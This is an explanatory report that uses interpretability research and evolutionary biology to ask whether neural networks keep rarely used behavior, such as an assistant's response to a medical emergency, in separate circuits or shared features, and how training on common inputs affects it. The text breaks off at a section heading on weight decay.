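# Whether Neural Networks Store Rare-Context Behavior in Separate Circuits or Shared Features

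## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using examples. One collection of weights has to serve every situation the network meets, and some situations are far more common than others. Suppose a language model works as an office assistant. It answers thousands of routine requests, mostly for letters and spreadsheets, and then a user writes that a colleague has collapsed and is not breathing. Some of the weights determine whether the model tells the user to call an ambulance or asks about a spreadsheet. The question is whether those weights also help produce the routine replies or affect the model's output only in emergencies.

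A network could store rare-context behavior in separate circuits, in features shared with routine work, or in a mix of the two. If the weights that produce a model's behavior in an emergency are inactive during routine work, training on letters and spreadsheets changes them little, and nobody can tell what state they are in by watching that work. If routine work uses those weights, an adjustment that improves the letters may also change how the model behaves in an emergency.

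In this report, a context is a kind of input or situation, such as a topic, a task or a set of stakes. Rare-context behavior is what a network does in contexts that rarely or never appear in training or ordinary use. Common-context training updates the network's weights using only contexts that appear frequently. This is often done through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset.

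### The parts of a network

Weights stay fixed once training ends. The network uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, from each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector passes through the network's layers as the residual stream, a running total that every part can read from and add to. Attention heads carry information between token positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks consist of neurons and work on each position separately. If x is the vector in the stream, a neuron adds φ(r · x + b) w to it, where r holds the weights with which the neuron reads, b is a constant, φ is a function that maps negative values to roughly zero, and w is the vector that the neuron writes.

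A component is a built-in part such as an attention head or a whole MLP block. Language models have far fewer components than neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in models with two to four billion weights.

Neurons and attention heads need not match concepts a person would recognize. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads do the same. Researchers therefore also look for features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents some property of the input or of the planned output, such as "this text is in French". A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some of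 the directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of another, an error called interference.

A circuit is the set of components or features, with their connections, that produces one behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a small made-up example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron activates when both words are present and makes "Prize" the likely next word.

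The circuit for the emergency would have at least a recognition part, which detects that someone is in danger, and a production part, which carries out the behavior, in this case writing short, urgent instructions. The network might store the two differently, with separate weights for detecting medical danger but shared weights for writing instructions, recipes and software manuals. It also matters whether the network has stored a single item, such as the ambulance service's telephone number, or something closer to a disposition (a general tendency of conduct, like honesty), such as readiness to drop a task when a life is at stake.

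### Separable and shared storage

Intervening on a network can show whether it stores rare behavior separately or in shared features. Storage is separable if one can change or remove the parts that produce a rare behavior with little effect on common behavior, and vice versa. It is shared if the rare behavior depends on weights or features that common behavior also uses. Both are matters of degree, and separability can hold in only one direction. For example, an assistant that loses its emergency conduct may still write good letters, but one that can no longer read will fail at both.

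These definitions don't depend on where the machinery is located. A function can be spread over many neurons in many layers and still be separable, so long as those neurons do little else. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). In six models of 24 to 123 billion weights, they identified the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most to each task. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but they were largely different neurons. Disabling the set for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9 percent on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. The contrast was weakest for social reasoning, where the reductions were 7.9 and 2.0 percent. None of the four domains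 is rare, so the result is evidence that networks can separate functions, but it doesn't show whether they do so for emergencies.

The word "distributed" can be confusing, because neurons can be spread out and still be separable in the sense used here. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Distributed Specialization* that the neurons with the most influence on predicting rare words are spread out rather than tightly clustered, with no attention heads reserved for them. They call this organization distributed as opposed to modular. Testing whether these neurons are separable requires disabling them and comparing how much the predictions of rare and common words worsen.

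### Four levels at which behaviors can overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 100 neurons with 20 in common score 20/180, or about 0.11. Scores should be compared with a chance baseline, which is higher for larger sets. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of a network's neurons score about 0.05, while two that each contain a thousandth score about 0.0005. In the study by Han and colleagues, neurons for tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for tasks within a domain. The 3.0 percent is still well above the chance level for sets containing a thousandth of the neurons, partly because the neurons are concentrated in the same layers.

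Researchers have measured overlap between components, neurons, directions of activity and directions in the weights, and these measurements can give conflicting results for the same pair of behaviors. Li and Subramani provide the plainest example. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. At the level of components, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, and disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. At the level of neurons, the overlap was near zero for almost every pair, and the difference in performance loss was 29.4 points. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but share almost none of its neurons.

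Neuron circuits differ between tasks, but they also differ a good deal between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 percent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6 percent for components. Low overlap between the neuron circuits for a rare and a common behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two behaviors use separate circuits.

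Even in a network of two neurons, features can share neurons without sharing a direction of activity. Suppose one feature drives the pair in the pattern (1, 1) and another in the pattern (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, so the features share both neurons. But the two patterns are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so an intervention along one direction doesn't change the activity along the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation of this kind in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain why a neuron that responds to several things doesn't prove that the features overlap.

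A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u, so the matrix turns x into the sum of all the terms (v · x) u. A piece contributes nothing when its v is at right angles to x, however large its weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small, 67-million-weight language model into such pieces, looking for a split in which any given input needs only a small fraction of them. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. Two behaviors may therefore use the same head but depend on different weights within it.

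One can also ask which weights training changes, as opposed to which weights a behavior uses. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a four-billion-weight model in mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They compared the tenth of neurons that training changed most in each domain, and no pair of domains reached a Jaccard overlap of 0.19. For the tenth of neurons most active at run time, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515. When the model was trained on the domains in sequence, its mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 after the question-answering and writing stages, although the training signals for mathematics and question answering, taken over the whole model, were close to perpendicular throughout joint training. The later stages mostly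 changed different neurons from those changed by mathematics training, but they still affected mathematics through neurons that it shared with question answering.

Even comparing the edits themselves can mislead if it is done weight by weight. Shuffling the columns of an update would leave every weight-by-weight statistic unchanged but completely change the main directions in which the update moves the network. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares these directions for updates produced by fine-tuning a single network on eight unrelated datasets. It uses the mean squared cosine between two sets of directions, which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. The average over all pairs was 0.179, and even the least entangled pair scored 0.130.

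Training changes weights, so the weight level is the most relevant to the question about the emergency. It is also the hardest level to measure, and much of the evidence comes from components and neurons.

### How researchers measure, and what they miss

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which behaviors get worse. Researchers set the part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and run the network again. One problem with this method is that other parts may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this phenomenon after finding that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70 percent of the lost effect.

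In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that other parts of a network don't really start compensating after an ablation. They gradually weakened the one or two neurons that carry much of a model's judgment of whether a statement is true, and tracked the parts downstream. For 68 of 81 such parts, across four models, the contribution to the judgment followed a straight line, E(λ) = a + γλ, where λ is 1 in the normal network, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with the signal reversed. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, meaning these parts were already counteracting the signal in the normal network and ablation removed what they counteracted. On either account, a part can matter more than its removal suggests. If common behavior survives ablation of the machinery for a rare behavior, the storage may be separable, or the rest of the network may have offset the loss.

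Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal activity from one run into another to find which parts produce a given effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one part at a time with the saved values. If overwriting a part shifts the answer from Rome toward Paris, that part handles the landmark. The method does not detect parts that do the same work for both sentences, such as those that register English or a question of location. Han and colleagues chose their neurons by a fast approximation to this method, using pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so the domains they found to be separate may still rely on shared parts that these pairs could not reveal.

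The result also depends on the direction of copying. If a behavior needs two parts together, copying corrupted activity into either part during a clean run disrupts the behavior, which reveals that both matter, but restoring only one part in a corrupted run has no effect. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, while corrupting only one has no effect. A patching result covers only the kind of prompt tested, which is a serious limit when the prompts are routine and the question is about emergencies.

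Pruning instead looks for a small set of parts that can sustain the behavior with the rest switched off. In a common version, each part gets an adjustable switch, and an automatic search turns off as many parts as it can while keeping the output correct. The remaining set may not be the only one that works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes pairs of circuits for the same task that shared 49 to 67 percent of their parts but only 4 to 6 percent of their connections. The circuits found for a rare and a common behavior could therefore differ this much even if both behaviors use the same machinery.

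Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding features, are small auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to build it. Dictionaries built from chat transcripts had a good direction for refusing harmful requests, which those built from general text tended to lack.

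A worse problem is that sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, a few frequent and most rare. Each design accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the features they recovered were frequent ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) had already proposed specialized autoencoders because ordinary ones represented rare concepts poorly. So if an autoencoder shows no separate feature for emergencies, that is weak evidence that the network lacks one.

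The Jaccard index has all these faults too, because someone must first decide what goes into each set. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that the important attention heads of two trained networks overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in importance, but far less when they broke ties at random. Li and Subramani ran two methods of scoring components on the same tasks. The two circuits for a single task overlapped by 0.23, less than the circuits for two different tasks did under one method. Overlap figures are best read alongside an ablation and compared with other figures from the same procedure.

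### Three meanings of "rare"

A context can be rare because the training data contained few examples of it. Liu and colleagues apply this sense to single tokens, calling a token rare if its frequency in a body of text falls below the 15th percentile. They first excluded the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically. Having few training examples limits how well a network develops the mechanisms for handling a context.

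A context can also be common in training but rare in use. The office assistant may have trained on thousands of first-aid manuals and hospital dramas but encounter only one real emergency in use. The mechanism behind its response may work well at first, and the risk is that later training on other things damages it without anyone noticing. An extreme case is a behavior that someone plants behind a secret trigger phrase, which appears many times in training and almost never in use.

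Finally, a context may never have come up, in training or since. The network's response to it must then come from weights that training shaped for other inputs or left near their random starting values. Training cannot have built anything for that context alone, so the network probably relies on some kind of sharing, though its response may be poor.

### Why the answer matters for selection

Developers usually train several versions of a network, compare their performance and keep the better ones. This is selection among variants, and it is based almost entirely on behavior in common contexts. If the assistant's conduct in emergencies is stored separately from its letter writing, a version in which that conduct has decayed will write letters as well as one in which it is intact, so selection on letters will not favor either. Biologists call a similar process mutation accumulation, in which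 a function is used so rarely that selection is too weak to remove the random changes that degrade it. If the storage is shared, selection on letters also changes conduct in emergencies as a side effect, for better or worse. Biologists call this pleiotropy, in which one gene (or by extension one weight) affects several traits. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of side effect. In four language models, fine-tuning on Yelp reviews improved performance on a second sentiment test, which shared between 17 and 45 percent of its important components with the Yelp task. The paper also reports that the more two tasks overlapped, the more fine-tuning on one tended to damage the other.

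## Genes used only in rare environments

The theory of mutation accumulation began as an explanation of aging. In *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, a 1952 lecture reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*, Peter Medawar asked how inherited weaknesses of old age could survive natural selection. He first imagined a population that doesn't age, a laboratory's stock of 1,000 test tubes. Accidents break 10 percent of the tubes each month, and the survivors reproduce just fast enough to replace the broken ones. Old tubes are as sturdy and fertile as new ones, but there are fewer of them because they have had more time to break. At any moment there are about 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second and 81 in their third.

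Suppose an inherited flaw makes tubes break at a certain age. If that age is one month, the flaw is catastrophic. If it is one year, which about a quarter of the tubes reach, the flaw is fairly serious, but by then the tubes have produced most of their offspring. At five years it hardly matters, since fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long. Mutation keeps introducing such flaws, and selection is too weak to stop the late-acting ones from spreading. Medawar added that someone watching only tubes in everyday use could never be quite certain the five-year flaw existed. They would have to keep some tubes in a padded box until they were old. People discovered certain tumors in mice in much the same way, by keeping mice alive to ages that wild mice almost never reach.

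The lecture also describes a second way decline can evolve. Suppose a mutation raises the tubes' monthly birth rate from 10 to 11 percent but makes every tube burst at age two. Only about 8 percent of tubes live that long, so bursting reduces lifetime offspring by about 8 percent, while the higher birth rate adds 10 percent. The population with the mutation therefore grows faster than the one that could live forever. Williams (1957) based a theory of aging on this kind of trade-off, in which selection favors vigor in youth even though it reduces vigor later. Biologists use the term antagonistic pleiotropy for a mutation that helps in one setting and does harm in another. Unlike in mutation accumulation, selection actively spreads the harmful mutation.

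### How rare use weakens selection

Old age is one rare context among many. Organisms also carry genes for coping with starvation, drought or unusual food, and they express these genes (make the products the genes encode) only when those conditions occur. In *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, Van Dyken and Wade (2010) worked out how this affects selection. Every member of the population carries the gene and passes it on, but only a fraction φ expresses it. If a mutation in the gene lowers the fitness of those who express it by s, it lowers the average fitness of all its carriers by about φs. It makes little difference whether a few individuals express the gene in every generation or the whole population expresses it only in occasional generations.

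Selection has to compete with genetic drift, the chance variation in which individuals happen to leave offspring. Drift is weaker in large populations. It outweighs selection when a mutation's average cost falls below roughly 1/N, where N is the effective population size (the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift). Harmful mutations therefore build up in a conditionally expressed gene when

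N φ s < 1.

The table below uses the illustrative values N = 10,000, s = 0.001 and φ = 0.01. The last column gives the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population, divided by the chance for a mutation that has no effect. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the standard formula for this ratio is S/(e^S − 1), where S is 2N times the average reduction in fitness.

| Mutation (illustrative) | Average effect on fitness | N × effect | Chance of spreading, relative to a neutral mutation |
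|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.001 in a gene that all carriers express | −0.001 | −10 | 1 in 24 million |
| Costs 0.001 in a gene that 1 percent of carriers express | −0.00001 | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Same, and also costs 0.0005 in common conditions | −0.000505 | −5.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Same, but gains 0.0005 in common conditions | +0.000485 | +4.85 | 9.7 |

When a gene is used only rarely, a mutation that selection would otherwise almost certainly remove spreads nearly as easily as a harmless one. A small harmful effect in common conditions reverses this. The average fitness loss in the third row is 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.000505, and nearly all of it comes from the common conditions. Even a loss of 0.0001 in common conditions, a tenth of the loss in the rare environment, would bring the product back to about 1. The last row shows antagonistic pleiotropy, where the mutation does the same damage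 in the rare environment but selection spreads it because it helps in common conditions.

### Signs of decay in wild populations

The simplest case to check is a gene that only one sex expresses, for which φ = 1/2. Selection keeps a harmful mutation at a frequency of about the mutation rate divided by the average reduction in fitness it causes, so halving that reduction should double the variation between individuals. *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid* (Barker, Demuth and Wade, 2005) tested this in two species of fruit fly. Mothers express the gene *bicoid* for their eggs, while embryos of both sexes express its sister gene, *zerknüllt*. *Bicoid* was at least twice as variable as *zerknüllt* in the stretches that code for protein, but the two were equally variable in the noncoding stretches, where expression should make no difference.

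Medawar's prediction also holds up, though the effect is modest. In *Molecular evolution and the decline of purifying selection with age*, Cheng and Kirkpatrick (2021) compared genes that are most active early and late in life in humans, mice, fruit flies and mosquitoes. The late genes had relatively more protein-altering variation, from 12 percent more in humans to over 125 percent more in mosquitoes. Population size may explain some of this range. In small populations, drift already overwhelms selection on many genes in constant use, so rare use weakens selection less. Van Dyken and Wade likewise predict the strongest effect on genetic variation in large populations. However, age of expression accounted for at most 6 percent of the differences between genes in how quickly protein changes become permanent.

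The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a closer parallel to behavior in an emergency. It lives in soil as single cells, which gather into a slug and then a stalk topped with spores only when food runs out. Many generations of single-celled growth pass between these episodes. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 67 wild strains and identified 1,650 genes with more than 90 percent of their expression in this social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, compared with 46 to 72 in random sets of the same number of genes. Twelve were partly or wholly missing in at least one strain, compared with an expected 2 to 10.

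De Oliveira and colleagues found extra variation in the social genes, both in changes that alter the protein and in changes that don't, which fits a general weakening of selection. Earlier researchers had attributed the fast evolution of these genes to conflict between cells, since those that form the stalk die and those that become spores survive. But an arms race should reduce variation, because each winning mutation displaces its rivals, and a stable balance between rival strategies should preserve variation only where it alters the protein. De Oliveira and colleagues also considered whether the social genes were simply unimportant, but genes with conserved sequences and expression showed the same pattern. So did a set of genes that were not expressed at any stage they measured, which the mold presumably needs in other conditions. Selection on the social genes has weakened but not disappeared,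 since protein-altering changes still became permanent less often than silent ones.

*Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* reports a similar correlation in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, for genes that respond only to particular growing conditions. But a correlation doesn't establish which came first. According to *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, a review of work on social insects, a gene already under weak selection may drift until one form of the animal stops expressing it. Weak selection would then be a cause of rare expression as well as a result of it.

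### Bacteria that met only glucose

In an experiment, researchers can establish the order of events because they choose when a function falls out of use. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask. The ancestor could grow on many other foods, but selection no longer directly favored that ability.

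After 20,000 generations, fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 percent. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured how strongly the bacteria respired on other foods, found widespread losses and attributed them to antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help in one environment do harm in another. Cooper (2014) gives the reasons in *The Origins of Specialization*. The losses appeared early, while the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest. They also recurred across populations, whereas random mutations should damage different functions in different populations. The ancestor's mutation rate was about one per thousand generations, so only a handful of neutral mutations could have taken over a population by then. Some populations had become mutators, with defects in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If random mutations were the cause, the mutators should have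 lost clearly more than the other populations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had improved. They therefore measured growth directly and got different results. At 20,000 generations, evolved strains grew faster than the ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food and more slowly in 99. By 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 and more slowly in 167.

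The mutators account for the reversal. They went from 47 gains and 41 losses to 39 gains and 115 losses by 50,000 generations, when the other populations still had more gains (80) than losses (52). Many of the mutators' defects seemed to come from mutations that make proteins unstable. Cooling the cultures from 37 to 30 degrees Celsius should help such proteins keep their shape, and it restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which mutators had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other populations.

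Leiby and Marx concluded that mutation accumulation was the main cause of specialization. Cooper accepted that the mutators' losses came from an absence of selection but held that pleiotropy had also shaped the populations, in both helpful and harmful ways. Some early losses that researchers had linked to selection, such as those on maltose and galactose, later became complete. Both papers suggest that decay is slow. Populations with a normal mutation rate showed no general decline after 50,000 generations without use, even though Leiby and Marx had chosen most of the foods because the respiration test had shown widespread losses on them.

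### When common use protects a rare function

The decay may be slow partly because glucose-fed bacteria still have to build every part of a new cell. As Cooper points out, some of the reactions that break down other foods share intermediate products with the pathways that build cell parts, so selection for growth on glucose may preserve some of the machinery for other foods. Leiby and Marx tested a simple version of this idea by using a metabolic model to estimate how similar the reactions for each food are to those for glucose. The similarity did not predict which foods the bacteria would lose the ability to use. Broad overlap in machinery may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a particular mutation.

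A more direct approach is to test how many functions each mutation affects on its own. In *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018) restarted each of 38 lines of *E. coli* from a single random colony every day, which removes almost all selection except against lethal mutations. They isolated 80 strains that each differed from their immediate ancestor by one mutation and measured their growth on 11 carbon sources. The 80 strains and 55 pairs of sources gave 4,400 comparisons. The mutation affected growth on both sources in about 46 percent of these, in the same direction in 35 percent and in opposite directions in 11 percent. So when a mutation affected growth on two sources, selection for growth on one would usually have changed growth on the other in the same direction.

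The 46 percent figure probably understates how often selection on one food affects growth on another. Sane and colleagues counted only changes in growth of more than 5 percent, but in the illustrative case above, a side effect one hundredth that size was enough to restore selection. However, the 11 sources all feed the same central metabolism, so the share may well be lower for functions that have less in common.

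Researchers can observe the sharing directly in computer programs that evolve. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program can earn extra time by performing logic functions on numbers it receives. In an earlier experiment, ten populations had evolved from an ancestor that performed several functions, but only one of these, EQU, earned a reward. All ten populations kept OR, which earned nothing. Seven lost every other unrewarded function, and the remaining three each kept one more.

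Ostrowski and colleagues disabled the ancestor's instructions one by one to see which functions each supported. Every instruction required for OR was also required for EQU, so a mutation that broke OR also forfeited the reward for EQU. EQU required further instructions as well. In a nested layout like this, a rare function is safe if all its parts serve the common one, but any extra parts can still decay. The team found that responses were often lopsided, with selection for one function improving a second, while selection for the second eliminated the first.

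Evolution could separate most pairs of functions that shared code. The researchers tested this by rewarding one function and penalizing the other, in 100 populations for each combination. The programs could always have computed the functions independently, but reusing code was more efficient.

*Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* (Wang and DuBose, 2025) models the degree of sharing as r, the share of a trait's expression that goes to the rare form of the organism. At r = 1 only the rare form uses the trait, and at r = 0.5 both forms use it equally. While the rare form never appears, selection on the trait is proportional to (1 − r)², which is zero for an unshared trait, but mutation adds the same amount of variation every generation. With the paper's simulation settings, the formulas predict that after 50 generations without the rare form, average fitness in the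 rare environment is about 0.71 for an unshared trait and 0.97 for an evenly shared one, where 1 means no damage. Selection accounts for less than half of that difference. The model also gives a shared trait less weight in the rare form, which alone would raise fitness from 0.71 to about 0.89.

Wang and DuBose found that sharing matters most when a trait is expressed most rarely, because a frequently used trait gets enough direct selection to maintain it. When they also let r mutate, the rare form decayed faster, and in some conditions selection on the everyday form made the two forms diverge. Changes that improve common performance can therefore remove the protection a function gets from being shared.

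### Why organisms have separate machinery at all

Even if sharing protects rare functions, it also forces compromises, which explains why organisms have so many genes used only in rare environments. A gene that serves two environments can't be ideal for both if they require different things. Snell-Rood, Van Dyken and colleagues develop this point in *Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution* (2010), a review of phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different environments. They focus on modular gene networks, groups of genes that work together in one environment and have little effect in others. Because the networks are separate, selection can adapt each trait to its own environment without making the others worse.

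The same separation removes the protection of common use, so a network accumulates mutations while it is idle. Snell-Rood and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between the range of traits an organism can produce on demand and how well it can maintain them. Horned beetles of the genus *Onthophagus*, whose males develop into different forms depending on how well they ate as larvae, fit this prediction. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* reports that genes expressed more in one form have diverged more than genes that the forms share. In Van Dyken and Wade's theory, genes accumulate more damage the more rarely they are expressed, and some eventually become nonfunctional.

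### What the argument requires

A function can decay in this way only if the mutations that damage it have almost no effect elsewhere. The amount of machinery that the rare and common functions share is only a rough guide to whether this is true. The condition is strict, because in the illustrative case a side effect a tenth as large as the damage in the rare environment was enough to restore selection against the mutation.

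There must also be a steady supply of random change. Mutations arise regardless of what a gene does, and they are harmful on average because there are more ways to break a working part than to improve it. Mutations that have no effect in current conditions become permanent at the rate they arise, regardless of population size. This is why the mutator bacteria, which mutate faster, lost so much more than the others. The condition may not hold in a neural network, because training computes each update from examples instead of drawing it at random.

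Finally, selection in the rare environment must be weak, and rarity alone doesn't guarantee that. Nφ is the number of individuals that use the function in a generation, 100 in the illustrative case, and a large population can keep it high even when φ is small. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) describes a related result: species that live in many environments are normally worse at fixing useful mutations for any one of them, but this disadvantage can vanish if their populations grow in proportion to the number of environments. The strength of selection also depends on how harmful the mutation is in the rare environment. If the mutation in the example reduced fitness there by 0.1 instead of 0.001, Nφs would be 10 again, and selection would preserve the function although only one carrier in a hundred needed it. When φ is zero, even a mutation that would be fatal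 in the rare environment can spread.

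## How training on common inputs changes a rare behavior

When a network is trained only on examples from common contexts, the effect on a rare behavior depends on which weights change and how the rare behavior uses those weights.

### The dot-product rule

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. In gradient descent, the simplest training method, each step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient:

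Δθ = −η ∇L_common

Here θ stands for all the weights and η is the step size.

Let f_rare be an output on a rare input, such as the office assistant's score for telling the user to call an ambulance. Its gradient lists how sensitive the score is to each weight. For a small step, the score changes by roughly the sum of each sensitivity times the change in that weight, which is the dot product ∇f_rare · Δθ. Substituting the training step gives

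Δf_rare ≈ −η (∇f_rare · ∇L_common)

A weight adds to this product only if the rare output and the common loss both depend on it. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the same rule for the loss on a single test example. They checked it with 100 test images on a 240,000-weight network that classifies handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978.

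*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the overlap between two inputs' gradients to measure how similar the network treats them as being. After a training step on an image of a 4, the probability of the answer "4" rises for other 4s and also for 9s, which look similar, but hardly changes for digits that look different. Predicting changes over many steps also requires these similarities to stay fairly stable. They apparently did in one 14-billion-parameter model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a first-step calculation of this kind correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with changes over as many as 375 steps.

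### A model with three weights

Suppose a network has three weights, a, c and r. Its common output is a + c and its rare output is a + r. All three weights start at 0.5, so both outputs are 1.0. A developer raises the target for the common output from 1.0 to 1.2 and trains on the loss ½(a + c − 1.2)².

The gradient is −0.2 for a, −0.2 for c and 0 for r. One step of size 0.5 raises a and c by 0.1 each, which brings the common output to its target. The step also raises the rare output by 0.1, to 1.1, although no training example involved it. The rule gives the same change. The rare output's sensitivities to a, c and r are 1, 0 and 1, so their dot product with the gradient is −0.2, and multiplying by −0.5 gives 0.1.

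If the rare output were q + r, which uses neither of the common weights, it would stay at 1.0. A rare output that shares weights can also stay the same. For example, a − c uses both common weights but stays at zero because a and c rise by the same amount. A rare output of r − a would fall by 0.1. The direction of the change depends on how each behavior uses the shared weight.

The behavior that a private weight supports can also change while the weight stays the same. If the rare output is the product a × r, it rises from 0.25 to 0.30 when a rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though r doesn't change. Real networks contain many such products because each layer operates on the outputs of earlier layers. Training on letters might change the input to an emergency-detecting neuron without changing any of the neuron's weights.

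### The rule and forgetting in language models

The rule also predicts which old abilities a language model will lose. Training raises the loss on an old question when the gradients for the old and new material have a negative dot product. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this by training five models on multiple-choice questions they had answered wrongly, then retesting them on questions they had answered correctly. They divided the old questions with negative products into thirds by the size of the product. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a 1.5-billion-weight model forgot 48.9 percent of the questions in the third with the most negative products and 1.4 percent in the third closest to zero. The difference was much smaller for one model on medical questions, at 12.6 and 11.1 percent.

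In the MMLU case, 52.3 percent of weights contributed to forgetting and the rest worked against it, but the harmful contributions were more than two and a half times as large in total. When Yang and colleagues froze the harmful weights during training, the model learned as many new questions as under ordinary fine-tuning and forgot none of the old ones, compared with 188 without freezing. They needed the old questions to identify the harmful weights, so a developer who has no examples of emergencies can't protect emergency conduct this way.

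### Why unused weights are normally preserved

A neuron might stay off for every routine request and turn on only when someone is in danger. If its output is exactly zero on all common inputs, and would stay zero under small changes to its weights, then the loss on common inputs has zero gradient with respect to those weights. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does not change them, no matter how many steps it runs.

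The main difference from biology is that gradient descent doesn't damage unused weights, whereas mutation damages unused genes. A rare behavior stored in separate weights should therefore survive training on common inputs unless something other than the gradient changes those weights.

However, the gradient must be exactly zero, because most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A tiny gradient that always has the same sign can then move a weight almost as far as a large one. The more general formula, Δf_rare ≈ ∇f_rare · Δθ, still applies, but Δθ is now Adam's update.

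*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) shows that training can change a language model's output weights even for tokens that never appear in the new data. A language model has an input table, with a row of weights for each token it reads, and an output table, with a row it uses to score each token as the possible next one. At every position, training slightly lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens, including the absent ones. The output rows for absent tokens therefore keep moving in a consistent direction, while their input rows receive no gradient.

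The team trained several models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting material from earlier training, such as English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31 to 51 percent of this forgetting in five settings. Freezing the corresponding input weights changed forgetting by no more than 1.5 percent. Between 35 and 51 percent of all input weights had received no gradient.

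### Weight decay

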